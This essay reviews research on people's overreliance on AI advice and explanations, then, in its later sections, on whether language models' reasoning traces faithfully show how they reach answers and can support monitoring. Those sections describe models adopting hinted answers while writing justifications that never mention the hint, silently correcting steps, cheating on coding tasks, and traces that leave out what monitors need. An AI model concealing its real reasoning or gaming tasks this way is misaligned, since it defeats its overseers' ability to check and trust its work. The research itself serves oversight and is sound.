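When the AI's advice was wrong, about half the people working alone found the right ingredient, but hardly anyone did after seeing the AI's suggestion. Forcing partly reduced this effect but didn't improve overall accuracy. Since the advice was wrong in a quarter of the cases, the figures imply that accuracy when the advice was right fell from about 72% to 67% with forcing. People also tended to give lower ratings to the designs that helped them resist the AI's errors.

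Buçinca and colleagues report no group that saw the advice without explanations, so the experiment cannot show how much the explanations contributed to the damage.

Later evidence on making people decide first is less encouraging. In an experiment by Spillner and colleagues, half of the participants had to record their own judgement of each student before seeing the AI's. They were more likely to accept the AI's wrong advice than participants who saw its judgement immediately, with odds about 1.6 times as high. Explanations had no significant effect on overreliance. Buçinca and colleagues' study differed in several ways. It pooled three kinds of forcing, only one of which made people decide first. Its participants could also see in the picture what the AI had missed, whereas a student's record doesn't show whether the student will graduate.

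These participants were mostly members of the public with little at stake. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested professionals in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a randomised trial in the medical journal *JAMA*. They gave 457 American clinicians descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and asked whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without AI, the clinicians were 73% accurate. They then saw predictions from a standard model for some patients and from a deliberately biased model for others. About half the clinicians also saw heat maps, which could have exposed the bias by highlighting irrelevant parts of the X-ray.

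| Change in accuracy from 73%, in percentage points | Predictions alone | Predictions with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, the heat maps' effect on accuracy was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the heat maps may have helped somewhat. But even a gain of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians less accurate than they were without any AI. Unlike Ferrario and Loi's dermatologist, most of the clinicians whom the biased model misled did not recover with the help of a heat map.

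### The cost of checking an answer

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that such failures are not inevitable. On their account, people decide whether to check an AI's answer by weighing the effort against what they stand to gain. In a simplified form, checking is worthwhile when

*p* × *b* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the AI is wrong, *b* is the value of catching an error and *c* is the effort of checking. If the AI is wrong one time in five and catching an error is worth $1, people should be willing to spend up to 20 cents' worth of effort on each answer. If working out the answer themselves would take 50 cents' worth, they will accept whatever the AI suggests. An explanation that lets them check it for 10 cents will change their behaviour, but one that takes 40 cents' worth of effort to evaluate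 will not.

Explanations should therefore reduce overreliance only if they make answers easy enough to verify. Mazes are a good test because finding a way through one can take a long time, while checking whether a proposed route hits a wall is quick. Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five experiments in which 731 people in total looked for maze exits with help from a simulated AI.

On easy mazes, people accepted a model's wrong answers equally often with and without explanations. On harder mazes, where checking an explanation saved more work, explanations reduced overreliance. In two further experiments, explanations that took less effort to understand reduced overreliance more. In the fourth experiment, people overrelied less when a correct answer paid more. In the last, people placed a higher monetary value on explanations when these were easy to understand and when the maze was hard.

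This account fits Bansal and colleagues' results. A few highlighted words do not show whether a review is positive overall, so participants still had to read the rest. Reading a whole review took them only about 17 seconds. For the law questions, the explanation was an argument, and the questions tested the skill of judging whether an argument is sound. The account also fits the trial with clinicians. A heat map shows which parts of an X-ray influenced a model, but a doctor still has to diagnose the patient to find out whether the model is right.

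This may also be why the type of explanation made so little difference in Haag's meta-analysis, since an attribution, an example and a counterfactual can all leave the user with the same work to do. Haag similarly suggests that an explanation helps when its form suits the task.

The meal experiment is harder to reconcile with the account. The AI listed the ingredients it had recognised, so participants could have found its mistake with little effort by comparing the list with the picture. Yet when the AI was wrong, 92% of their answers were wrong too. Vasconcelos and colleagues could reply that accepting the suggestion took even less effort and that participants had little to gain from checking, because the only bonus was $3 for the top performer in each batch. The partial success of cognitive forcing supports this reply. For example, people who had to wait 30 seconds anyway could use the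 time to think without being delayed further.

But the account can explain any result after the fact if researchers infer the effort and the reward from people's behaviour. It makes predictions only when they measure or control both independently of that behaviour, as in the maze experiments. It also does not explain why deciding first increased overreliance in Spillner and colleagues' experiment.

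Mazes are an unusually favourable case, because anyone can recognise a correct route once they see it. Doctors and judges often cannot recognise a correct prediction this way, because the answer lies in the future or depends on evidence they do not have. In such cases, no explanation can make the prediction easy to verify when they have to decide.

Explanations may still reveal that a model has learned something wrong. Bansal and colleagues cite the pneumonia model as a success, but the doctors in that case had a much easier job than the participants in most of these experiments. The doctors checked a general rule about asthma once against what they already knew, rather than evaluating a separate explanation for every patient, so their success is compatible with the poor results of case-by-case explanations.

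Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) go further in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, proposing that experts test and certify AI predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, instead of trying to build users' trust with post-hoc explanations. This would relieve users of most of the checking, but it works only if the test results remain valid for later cases. A good track record had the same weakness in the closed factory example.

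### Telling people about a model's limits

Developers can warn users in advance about a model's weaknesses instead of explaining each prediction. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested this with 418 people in the United Kingdom, who each evaluated an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. For each lesion, participants saw scores for the likelihood of melanoma and the reliability of the prediction, along with a heat map. They rated their trust in each prediction and estimated its accuracy, and the best estimators earned a bonus.

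Before they started, one group saw no examples, and three others saw examples of confident predictions, unconfident predictions or one of each. A fifth group saw one of each and also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's prediction, even though the lesion was the same.

The examples did not reliably change how closely people's trust matched the AI's performance. The warning had an inconsistent effect compared with seeing no examples. Ventura and colleagues compared the ratings of individual predictions with six measures of the AI's performance, and the warning's effect on trust was significant for only three. On a general questionnaire about trust in the system, the effect disappeared once they adjusted for pre-existing differences between the groups.

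The set of 15 lesions people saw seemed to matter far more than the introductions. It accounted for about 31% of the variation in how well their trust matched the AI's performance, while the introductions accounted for about 3%. Part of this gap arises because the AI did better on some sets than on others, so two people who gave identical trust ratings could get different calibration scores. The gap was much smaller for the trust ratings themselves, where the lesion set accounted for 6.4% of the variation and the introductions for 5.4%.

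People's trust also did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because they never found out which predictions were right. The study measured ratings rather than decisions, so it does not show whether the warning would have stopped anyone from following bad advice.

The warning may have had little effect because someone who knows that blurring can change a prediction still cannot tell which of 15 predictions is wrong. By contrast, in the research on machines that Lee and See reviewed, people coped well with faults they knew about beforehand, especially constant ones. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments, concludes that information improves calibration only when it helps people make a particular judgement, such as telling reliable systems from unreliable ones. If so, "less accurate for patients over 80" would be a more useful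 warning than "sometimes inaccurate".

A confidence score applies to a single prediction and takes almost no effort to read. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. After answering each one, participants saw a simulated AI's answer, labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the AI was confident in right answers and unconfident in wrong ones, but by only two points when the labels were reversed.

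The labels in the first group of puzzles almost gave away which answers were right, so people should not expect the same 20-point gain from a real model. The same participants saw both kinds of label and had no independent way to know which to believe. When the AI gave a wrong answer with high confidence, they often accepted it.

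## How explanations written by language models affect their readers

Most of the explanations in those experiments were highlighted words, heat maps or similar cases. Language models instead explain their own answers in fluent prose, usually without being asked. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) think this probably comes from training on human preferences, because people tend to prefer long, detailed responses. These explanations give reasons to accept the answer, but they don't necessarily describe how the model reached it.

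A detailed argument from a person is some evidence that they know the subject, because a good argument takes knowledge and effort. It is much weaker evidence from a language model, which can write a paragraph supporting almost any answer in seconds. For an experiment, Kim and colleagues asked ChatGPT why the right answer to each of 12 trivia questions was correct and why the wrong answer was correct, and it gave supporting details both times. Participants then rated how well each response justified its answer on a seven-point scale. Responses with explanations scored 5.52 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong answers.

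The explanations also discouraged further questions. Participants wanted to ask a follow-up question 65% of the time when they saw a wrong answer without an explanation, and 28% of the time when they saw one with an explanation. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) describes an experiment in which over 200 people reported nearly the same trust in deliberately misleading explanations of wrong answers as in honest explanations.

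### Exam problems that readers could not solve

People who can solve a problem themselves can ignore the explanation, which makes its effect hard to measure. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) therefore used mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants were high school graduates, who would understand the vocabulary but could rarely solve the problems. The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a language model whose full reasoning trace users can read.

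Each participant saw eight answers, four right and four wrong, and judged whether each was correct. They earned 25 cents for every correct judgement in addition to a fixed fee. Palod and colleagues assigned 25 people to each of five groups, which saw:

- the answer alone;
- the answer and R1's reasoning trace;
- the answer and a summary of the trace, similar to what many commercial chatbots display;
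- the answer and a one-sided explanation, in which another model argued that the answer was correct;
- the answer and a two-sided explanation, in which that model argued both for and against it.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
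| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

False trust is the share of accepted answers that were wrong:

false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

Palod and colleagues found the most false trust in the group that saw the answer without an explanation, yet they write that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations "significantly increased false trust" compared with the answer alone. They acknowledge this in a footnote and suggest that the participants who saw no explanation knew too little to tell right answers from wrong ones. That may explain the high figure, but it doesn't support the claim that explanations increased false trust. They also describe the two-sided explanation as the only one that led people both to accept more right answers and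 to reject more wrong ones, but the summaries did both too, by smaller amounts.

Part of the confusion comes from measuring false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Going by the percentages, people who saw only the answer accepted 58 right answers and 52 wrong ones, so their false trust was 52/110, or 47.3%. People who read one-sided explanations accepted 74 right answers and 58 wrong ones, so theirs was 58/132, or 43.9%. They accepted more wrong answers, but their false trust was lower because they also accepted many more right ones.

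Each group made only about 200 judgements. Even if every judgement were independent, chance could produce a difference between two groups of up to ten percentage points in accuracy, or about 14 points in the share of wrong answers accepted. No difference in those two columns exceeds its margin. The clearest effect is in the share of right answers accepted, which was about 14 points higher with a one-sided explanation or a trace, and even this only just exceeds what chance might produce. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that explanations made people more willing to accept right answers, but it doesn't show that any of them made people worse at judging or that two-sided explanations were the best.

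Participants also said whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said yes for 57% of the reasoning traces, which R1 wrote before answering, and for 83% of the one-sided explanations, which a different model wrote afterwards. Satisfying explanations gave people a sense of understanding R1 even when R1 had not written them.

Participants also judged answers less accurately when they found the trace helpful. They accepted 87% of those answers and judged 56% correctly. When they found the trace unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. Confusing traces may have led them to suspect an error, since most of the answers with unhelpful traces were wrong.

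### More acceptance of right and wrong advice

Larger experiments confirm that written explanations make people follow advice more often, but most do not find that explanations help people reject bad advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. Each person judged 16 listings with advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which was right about three-quarters of the time. People accepted correct advice 69.9% of the time without explanations and 74.6% with them. They rejected wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

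Overall accuracy rose by about three points because most of the advice was right. But even the best-performing group was right only 66.9% of the time, and its members would have done better by accepting every recommendation.

Half the participants also saw two separate assessments, one based on the photographs and one on the car's specifications. When the two agreed, seeing them made people more likely to accept right advice (80%, up from 71%) but less likely to reject wrong advice (25%, down from 37.5%). Mishra and colleagues had chosen the listings so that the advice was equally accurate whether or not the assessments agreed. Agreement was therefore no evidence that the advice was right, but participants treated it as confirmation. Both assessments also came from the same model, so they could share mistakes that two independent appraisers might not.

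An explanation can increase reliance on a language model without being especially persuasive. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people predict whether a person earned more than a certain income or whether a student passed a course. A language model gave its own prediction, either alone or with an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Only the neutral explanations significantly increased reliance over the prediction alone, although the researchers had expected more persuasive explanations to increase reliance and reduce accuracy. The extremely persuasive explanations, which often used exaggerated language, seem to have put some readers off and slowed their decisions.

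Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups. In an unplanned analysis by Marusich and colleagues, reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. This would explain why following the model more often did not make people more accurate, even though the model was usually right.

Explanations can also change how sure people are without changing their answers much. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to work out the missing panel in visual patterns. Participants answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then an explanation, either in prose or as a heat map. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 50% after they saw the AI's answer and was 49% after the explanation. Their confidence, on a five-point scale, went from 3.66 to 3.61 after the AI's answer, then rose to 3.81 after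 the explanation.

### Arguments for and against

One proposed remedy is to have the model also argue against its answer. Palod and colleagues compare this to peer review, in which an editor weighs a reviewer's case for publishing a paper against the case for rejecting it. If a model always argues both sides, readers can no longer treat the existence of an argument as a sign that the answer is right, and they may find an objection they would not have thought of.

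In the experiment, participants accepted 46.9% of wrong answers after reading both sides and 58.0% after reading only the case in favour. This is the largest difference in the column, but with groups of 25 it could still be due to chance. Two-sided explanations are promising but need a larger test.

But participants also accepted fewer right answers with two-sided explanations than with traces (67.7% compared with 75.0%). The two groups were equally accurate only because half of R1's answers in the experiment were wrong. If an AI were right nine times out of ten, and readers accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment, those with traces would judge 72% of answers correctly and those with two-sided explanations 66%. Showing readers the case against an answer is therefore most useful when the AI is often wrong, or when accepting a wrong answer does much more harm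 than rejecting a right one.

### Errors that readers can see

Another experiment by Cohen and colleagues provides the strongest evidence that a written explanation can help people catch errors. They gave 80 people logic questions from the American law school admission test, along with ChatGPT's answers, which were right on six questions out of ten.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Participants' accuracy |
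|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and the model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

With the model's explanations, participants accepted more right answers and corrected more wrong ones. They outperformed the AI alone but still missed more than half of its errors. In a similar experiment with 100 people and the visual puzzles, participants who read a model's explanation corrected only 16% of its errors, and no form of help worked significantly better than showing the answer alone.

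The difference between the tasks fits the view that explanations help when they make an answer easier to check. A logic question contains all the information needed to test an argument, so a reader can compare each step with the text. A description of shapes in a visual puzzle may be harder to compare with the picture. But each group had only 20 people, and Bansal and colleagues found no overall benefit from expert explanations on the same kind of logic question in a much larger study. Participants rated the model's explanations as clearer than the experts', which may partly explain why they did better. Another experiment would have to confirm the result before anyone could rely on it.

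Readers find some kinds of mistake more easily than others. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed 800 people a picture and a short story, with an AI's judgement of whether the behaviour in the story was morally acceptable. Each person read one chain of reasoning, into which the researchers had usually planted an error, and said whether it contained a factual or logical mistake. Participants reported a mistake in 69% of chains with a contradiction, 66% of those with an invented detail and 39% of those with a missing step. They also reported one in 16% of chains without a planted error, so some apparent detections were probably guesses.

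Readers can find a contradiction by comparing two sentences, but to notice a missing step they have to know what should be there. Park and colleagues found that missing steps were also the most common flaw in model reasoning that had no planted errors. A confident tone made readers less likely to report mistakes. Readers who agreed with the AI's verdict were also less likely to report them, but this is only a correlation. The researchers asked every participant directly whether there was an error, so people reading a chatbot's answer for their own purposes may notice fewer errors.

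Participants in Kim and colleagues' trivia experiment also accepted wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or when there was no explanation. According to one explanation, more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the population figures it gave, around 213 million for Brazil and around 430 million for the continent, put the share at about half. However, only three of the 12 explanations of wrong answers contradicted themselves. The researchers had not planted these contradictions, so the three questions may have differed from the others in some other way.

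In the used-car experiment, by contrast, showing people that the photographs and specifications led to different verdicts had almost no effect. They rejected 46% of wrong advice when they could not see the disagreement and 47% when they could. Participants could see that the price was reasonable according to one assessment and too high according to the other, but not which assessment was wrong, whereas anyone who noticed the population figures could work out the right answer from them. A visible inconsistency seems most useful when it also shows the reader what is wrong.

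Readers may not prefer the layout of an explanation that helps them most. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026), 50 people compared six ways of presenting a model's reasoning on problems in arithmetic, logic and factual research. Participants preferred formats that began with a plan or divided the problem into smaller ones, but they were better at noticing and locating planted errors in plain step-by-step text. They also reported errors in correct reasoning more often when using the formats they preferred.

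### Sources and evidence

A source lets readers check a claim against something the model did not write. In Kim and colleagues' main experiment, 308 people each answered eight trivia questions with help from an AI that was right half the time. Its answers came with an explanation, three links to web pages, both, or neither.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when AI was right | Agreed when AI was wrong | Participants' accuracy |
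|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Without explanations or sources, people agreed with the AI's wrong answers more often than with its right ones. This is probably because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people get wrong, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water, so the AI's wrong answers tended to match what people already believed. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources alone raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, as appropriate reliance requires. Adding an explanation to the sources raised agreement with wrong answers by almost nine points, offsetting most of the sources' benefit for those answers.

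Participants opened at least one link only 22% to 28% of the time. Forty-five people said they had submitted a different answer from the AI's when a linked page contradicted it. Others said that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible. Trusting the links unopened was fairly harmless in this study, because the pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate. It would be more harmful when the sources do not exist or do not support the claims, and language models have cited such sources.

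More people check evidence when it is easy to reach. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to evaluate an AI's verdicts on eight claims, such as the claim that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. Half the verdicts were wrong. Two documents the AI had used were on the same screen, one click away. According to one of the documents for the windmill claim, the idea came from a misleading quotation, and a windmill on a good site could generate the energy used to build it in three years or less.

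Some participants read an explanation of the AI's verdict or of its uncertainty, but neither made a significant difference to how often they relied on the AI. Overall, participants used 73% of its right verdicts and 36% of its wrong ones. Explanations did reduce checking. Without one, 83% of participants opened both documents for every claim, compared with 55% to 57% of those who had one. Across all participants, the figure was about 64%, and only three people never opened any documents.

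Warren and colleagues suggest that access to evidence can prevent the overreliance that explanations caused in earlier studies. Their experiment is consistent with this but cannot establish it, because all participants had access to the documents. Those who doubted a verdict could also "do more research" instead of giving a different answer, which may have made it easier to reject the AI's advice than in the trivia experiment.

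Evidence can also come from the question itself. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams with 16 AI systems. In one part of the game, the players agreed on an answer, then saw two AIs' answers, confidence scores and explanations before making a final choice. Their first answers were right 43% of the time and their final answers 82%. Someone who used hindsight to pick the better of the two AI answers every time would have scored 78%.

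Teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an AI's explanation cited specific clues from the question. One question asked which element is midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. The players correctly answered nitrogen. One AI used the right method but made an arithmetic mistake and answered carbon with 93% confidence, while the other answered nitrogen with 87%. The players could check the arithmetic, and they kept their answer despite the first AI's higher confidence.

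Gor and colleagues observed real matches and did not vary the explanations at random, so systems that cited clues may have been better or faced easier questions. Players tended to choose explanations that contained quotations or resembled the question's wording, although coherent reasoning was a better sign that an answer was right. Agreement also misled them, as it had misled the people judging car prices. When one AI repeated a team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, the team failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time.

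A system can also show readers where an answer is weak. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) asked 21 crowd workers which of two answers they trusted more, then asked again after adding truthful notes about each answer's sources or gaps. One note stated that an answer could not be traced to any document. Participants chose the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons without the notes and in 165 with them. Some still preferred the worse answer because it was clearer or gave more practical advice, and some considered sources irrelevant to subjective questions. The notes nearly revealed which answer was better, and they were accurate because the researchers had produced both answers and knew how each one fell short, whereas a chatbot may not correctly identify the weaknesses in its own answers.

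## Whether a language model's reasoning can be inspected

Checking a chatbot's answer against its sources may show whether the answer is right, but not how the model reached it. To investigate that, people can either read the reasoning trace the model wrote before answering or examine the calculations inside the network. Reading the trace is much easier, and a second model can read far more traces than any person could. But reading a trace counts as inspecting the model's reasoning only if the trace helped produce the answer.

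Many researchers assume that a language model's reasoning trace shows how it reached its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used reasoning traces also presented them as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of the 42 papers on medicine.

### The hint experiments

Turpin and colleagues (2023) raised the best-known doubts about this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions, preceded by worked examples in which the correct option was always in the same position. The models often picked the option in that position even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. In their written reasoning, the models gave detailed arguments for the wrong answers and, according to Barez and colleagues, never mentioned the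 position.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested newer models trained to reason at length before answering. They hinted at an answer in the prompt. When the models adopted that answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%.

Barez and colleagues use such results to argue that a trace is not an explanation. They say a trace is faithful only if its steps are sound, the answer depends on those steps, and the trace discloses everything relevant that influenced the answer. To test dependence, they suggest replacing a step with its opposite. If the answer stays the same, the step was irrelevant.

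The models in the hint experiments broke the disclosure rule. Barez and colleagues also describe models that silently correct their own mistakes. For example, a model calculating the perimeter of a right triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 cm writes that the longest side is 16 cm. A few lines later it adds 13 instead and gives the correct perimeter, 30 cm. Following the written steps would have given 33 cm, so the model must have worked out the 13 somewhere other than in the text.

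Barez and colleagues still see uses for traces, such as finding bugs and letting experts check an argument. They object to treating a trace as sufficient evidence of how a model reached its answer.

### When the model needs the text

The main reply is that hints are a special case, because a model can adopt a hinted answer without any reasoning. Harder tasks are different because a model can do only a limited number of calculations in sequence before it writes something. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it chooses each token by passing the text so far through a fixed number of layers. Writing down an intermediate result gets around the limit, because the result becomes part of the input for the next token.

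If a problem takes more sequential steps than the model's layers can perform, some of the reasoning has to pass through the text. Emmons and colleagues (2025) defend this view in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, summarise the finding by saying that traces tend to be faithful when the model needs them to perform well. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from several companies and institutes, takes a similar position. It says that reading traces for signs that a model intends to misbehave is imperfect but promising, and warns that the opportunity to do so may be fragile.

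This reply supports inspecting traces on hard tasks, but it does not establish that the words mean what they appear to mean. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, point out that a model may need to write text that does not describe its calculation. They cite Pfau and colleagues, who trained models to write rows of dots before answering. The dots improved the models' answers on some artificial problems because they let the network do more calculation, although a reader would have learned nothing from the dots.

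A model may settle on its answer before it writes the first word of its reasoning trace, in which case the trace has no effect on the answer. It may need the trace to reach the answer, even though the text doesn't describe how it got there. Or the trace may contain the reasoning itself, with each result used in the next step. A single trace can include passages of all three kinds, and they can look alike.

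### Measuring what a step contributes

Du and colleagues looked for a way to tell which steps matter. They define the importance of a step as the change it makes to the probability of the model's final answer:

importance = P(same answer, given the text up to and including the step) − P(same answer, given only the text before it)

They estimate it as follows:

1. They cut the trace off just before the step and let the model continue from there 50 times.
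2. They count how many of the continuations end in the original answer.
3. They do the same with the trace cut off just after the step.
4. They subtract the first proportion from the second.

In one trace, a model solving a competition geometry problem wrote that it might have made an error in setting up the problem and would check again. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. Only the later remark changed the probability of the final answer, although the two look equally important. It led the model to find a wrong sign and raised the probability from about 52% to about 94%.

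With only fifty continuations, chance alone can move the estimate by about 14 points in either direction when the true probability is 52%. Du and colleagues therefore looked for lasting shifts along the whole trace instead of judging each step separately. They called a step consequential if there was at least a 95% chance that it had changed the probability by more than ten points.

They applied this to Qwen3, a family of open models, using versions with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and mathematics problems ranging from school exercises to competition questions. Consequential steps were rare, making up about 1.8% of steps in the smallest model with its long-reasoning mode off and even fewer with it on. Almost all responses to the hardest problems contained at least one, but fewer responses to easy problems did. This supports the view that the written reasoning contributes more to the answer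 on hard tasks.

Du and colleagues also repeated the hint experiment with this measure. They gave the smallest model 100 stories in which most readers thought the author had behaved badly, and added a cue suggesting that the author was not in the wrong. The model's answer matched the cue 95% of the time when the cue was present and 37% when it was absent. The share of traces containing a consequential step fell from 58% without the cue to 15% with it. In most of the cued cases, the answer was nearly certain from the start and the reasoning added nothing.

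However, a step can score zero and still be necessary. Suppose a model always multiplies 17 by 24 by writing down 340 and 68 and adding them. The probability of reaching 408 is 100% before and after each step, so neither step counts as important, but the model might fail if it had to answer immediately. Du and colleagues acknowledge this and give a similar example from logic. Their measure finds steps that change the probability of an answer, but it cannot distinguish an unnecessary step from a necessary one that the model was certain to take.

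Du and colleagues also infer that, with long reasoning on, more problems are "effectively solved before the response begins". The share of responses in which the smallest model was likely to be right from the first step onwards rose from 24% to 61%. But they calculated that likelihood by letting the model write out the rest of its reasoning, so a high value at the start may mean either that the model already has the answer or that it can reliably work it out in the text.

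### Whether readers can find the important steps

Du and colleagues then tested whether the importance of a step is visible in the text. They asked language models to read traces and rate each step. The best of these judges did better than chance, but its score was only about a ninth of the highest achievable. (Even a perfect judge could not get full marks, because the measurements of importance are themselves estimates.)

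Judges trained on measured examples did better, but mainly on traces that ended in a wrong answer. For the 0.5% of steps that the better trained judges rated highest, the table gives the share that were actually consequential.

| | Traces with a wrong answer | Traces with a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Steps chosen at random | about 2% | about 2% |
| Steps chosen by a trained judge | 55–60% | 8–16% |
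| Best achievable | about 61% | 72% |

The judges may have succeeded with wrong answers partly by picking the last step, because the small models often produced a wrong answer suddenly at the end instead of building towards it. In a correct solution, the consequential step is the one where the model finds the way forward, and the judges mostly missed it. Using larger models as trained judges hardly helped, which suggests that the information needed to identify this step may not be in the text.

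Du and colleagues used language models as judges, not people. The traces in the main comparison also came from a very small model with its long-reasoning mode off. But the result is still a problem for anyone who points to the sentence in a trace where the model "realised" something, because that sentence may be mathematically correct and still have had no effect on the answer.

A correct answer does not settle the matter either. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, compare the steps that logically support a conclusion with the steps that influence what the model writes. Suppose step 5 of a trace follows from steps 2 and 4 alone. If steps 1 and 3 also change how likely the model is to write step 5, the model is relying on something that the argument doesn't show. They divide the total influence of earlier steps, *D*, into two parts:

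*D* = *D*₁ (influence beyond the logical support) + *D*₂ (influence from the logical support)

They measure unfaithfulness by the ratio *D*₁/*D*. Across mathematical problems and questions that required combining several facts, answers with less faithful traces were consistently more uncertain. Faithfulness had a weak or inconsistent relationship with correctness, so a user cannot take a run of right answers as evidence that the traces are faithful.

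### Five conditions for an informative trace

A person or a second model can use traces to monitor an AI system for mistakes or misconduct. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines a system's monitorability as how well others can tell, from its actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Davies and Bearman, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argue that monitoring through traces depends on a chain of five conditions, and they propose something that developers should report for each.

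| Condition | How it can fail | What developers should report |
|---|---|---|
| The trace exists, and the model needs it for complex reasoning | The model reasons internally instead | Access for qualified outsiders to raw traces and details of the model's design |
| People can read it | The wording drifts into shorthand | A legibility score from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow) |
| It reflects the actual computation | The model settles on an answer and justifies it afterwards, or the text is only scaffolding | Results from several kinds of faithfulness test |
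| A monitor reading it catches harmful behaviour | The monitor is too weak or makes mistakes | The share of harmful behaviour that the monitor misses |
| It adds to what the system's actions reveal | The trace is too poor to help, or the actions are revealing enough | How much better a monitor does with the trace than without it |

Each of these conditions is necessary, so a reasoning trace is of little use unless it is both legible and faithful to the model's actual reasoning. Legibility is the easiest to check, because a reader can see at once when a passage makes no sense.

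Davies and Bearman recommend several tests of faithfulness because each detects a different failure. Researchers can use hint tests to look for justifications that the model made up after settling on an answer. To find out whether the model uses the content of its reasoning trace, they can alter or delete steps and see whether its answers get worse. They can also reword the trace while keeping its meaning. If this makes the answers worse, the model was relying on the exact wording in a way that a reader would not have noticed.

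A comparison of what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026 found that all three had reported fully on how much reasoning traces add to monitoring, but only partly on the other four items. The companies also define legibility and faithfulness differently, so nobody can use the published figures to rank their models. Most of the figures come from the companies' own tests, which outsiders cannot repeat without the raw traces.

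### What developers report about current models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "substantial decrease" in the monitorability of the new model's traces compared with those of earlier models. In the tests, Astra performed a task, and a second model had to say whether a hint had influenced Astra's answer, which steps Astra had taken to solve a problem, or whether Astra had cheated on a coding task. The second model saw only the trace, only the actions and final answers, or everything.

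OpenAI scored the second model on both the cases it should flag and the cases it should clear. If the score is the product of the two success rates, a monitor that flags 80% of the first group and clears 90% of the second scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, while one that flags every case scores zero because it clears none of the second group.

Monitors that saw only Astra's traces scored lower than they did with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most trace lengths, mainly because Astra's traces are shorter, are empty more often, and tend to leave out the evidence a monitor needs. When OpenAI compared traces of similar length, the gap was much smaller for longer ones. Even if a short trace contains nothing false, it is incomplete by the standard of Barez and colleagues.

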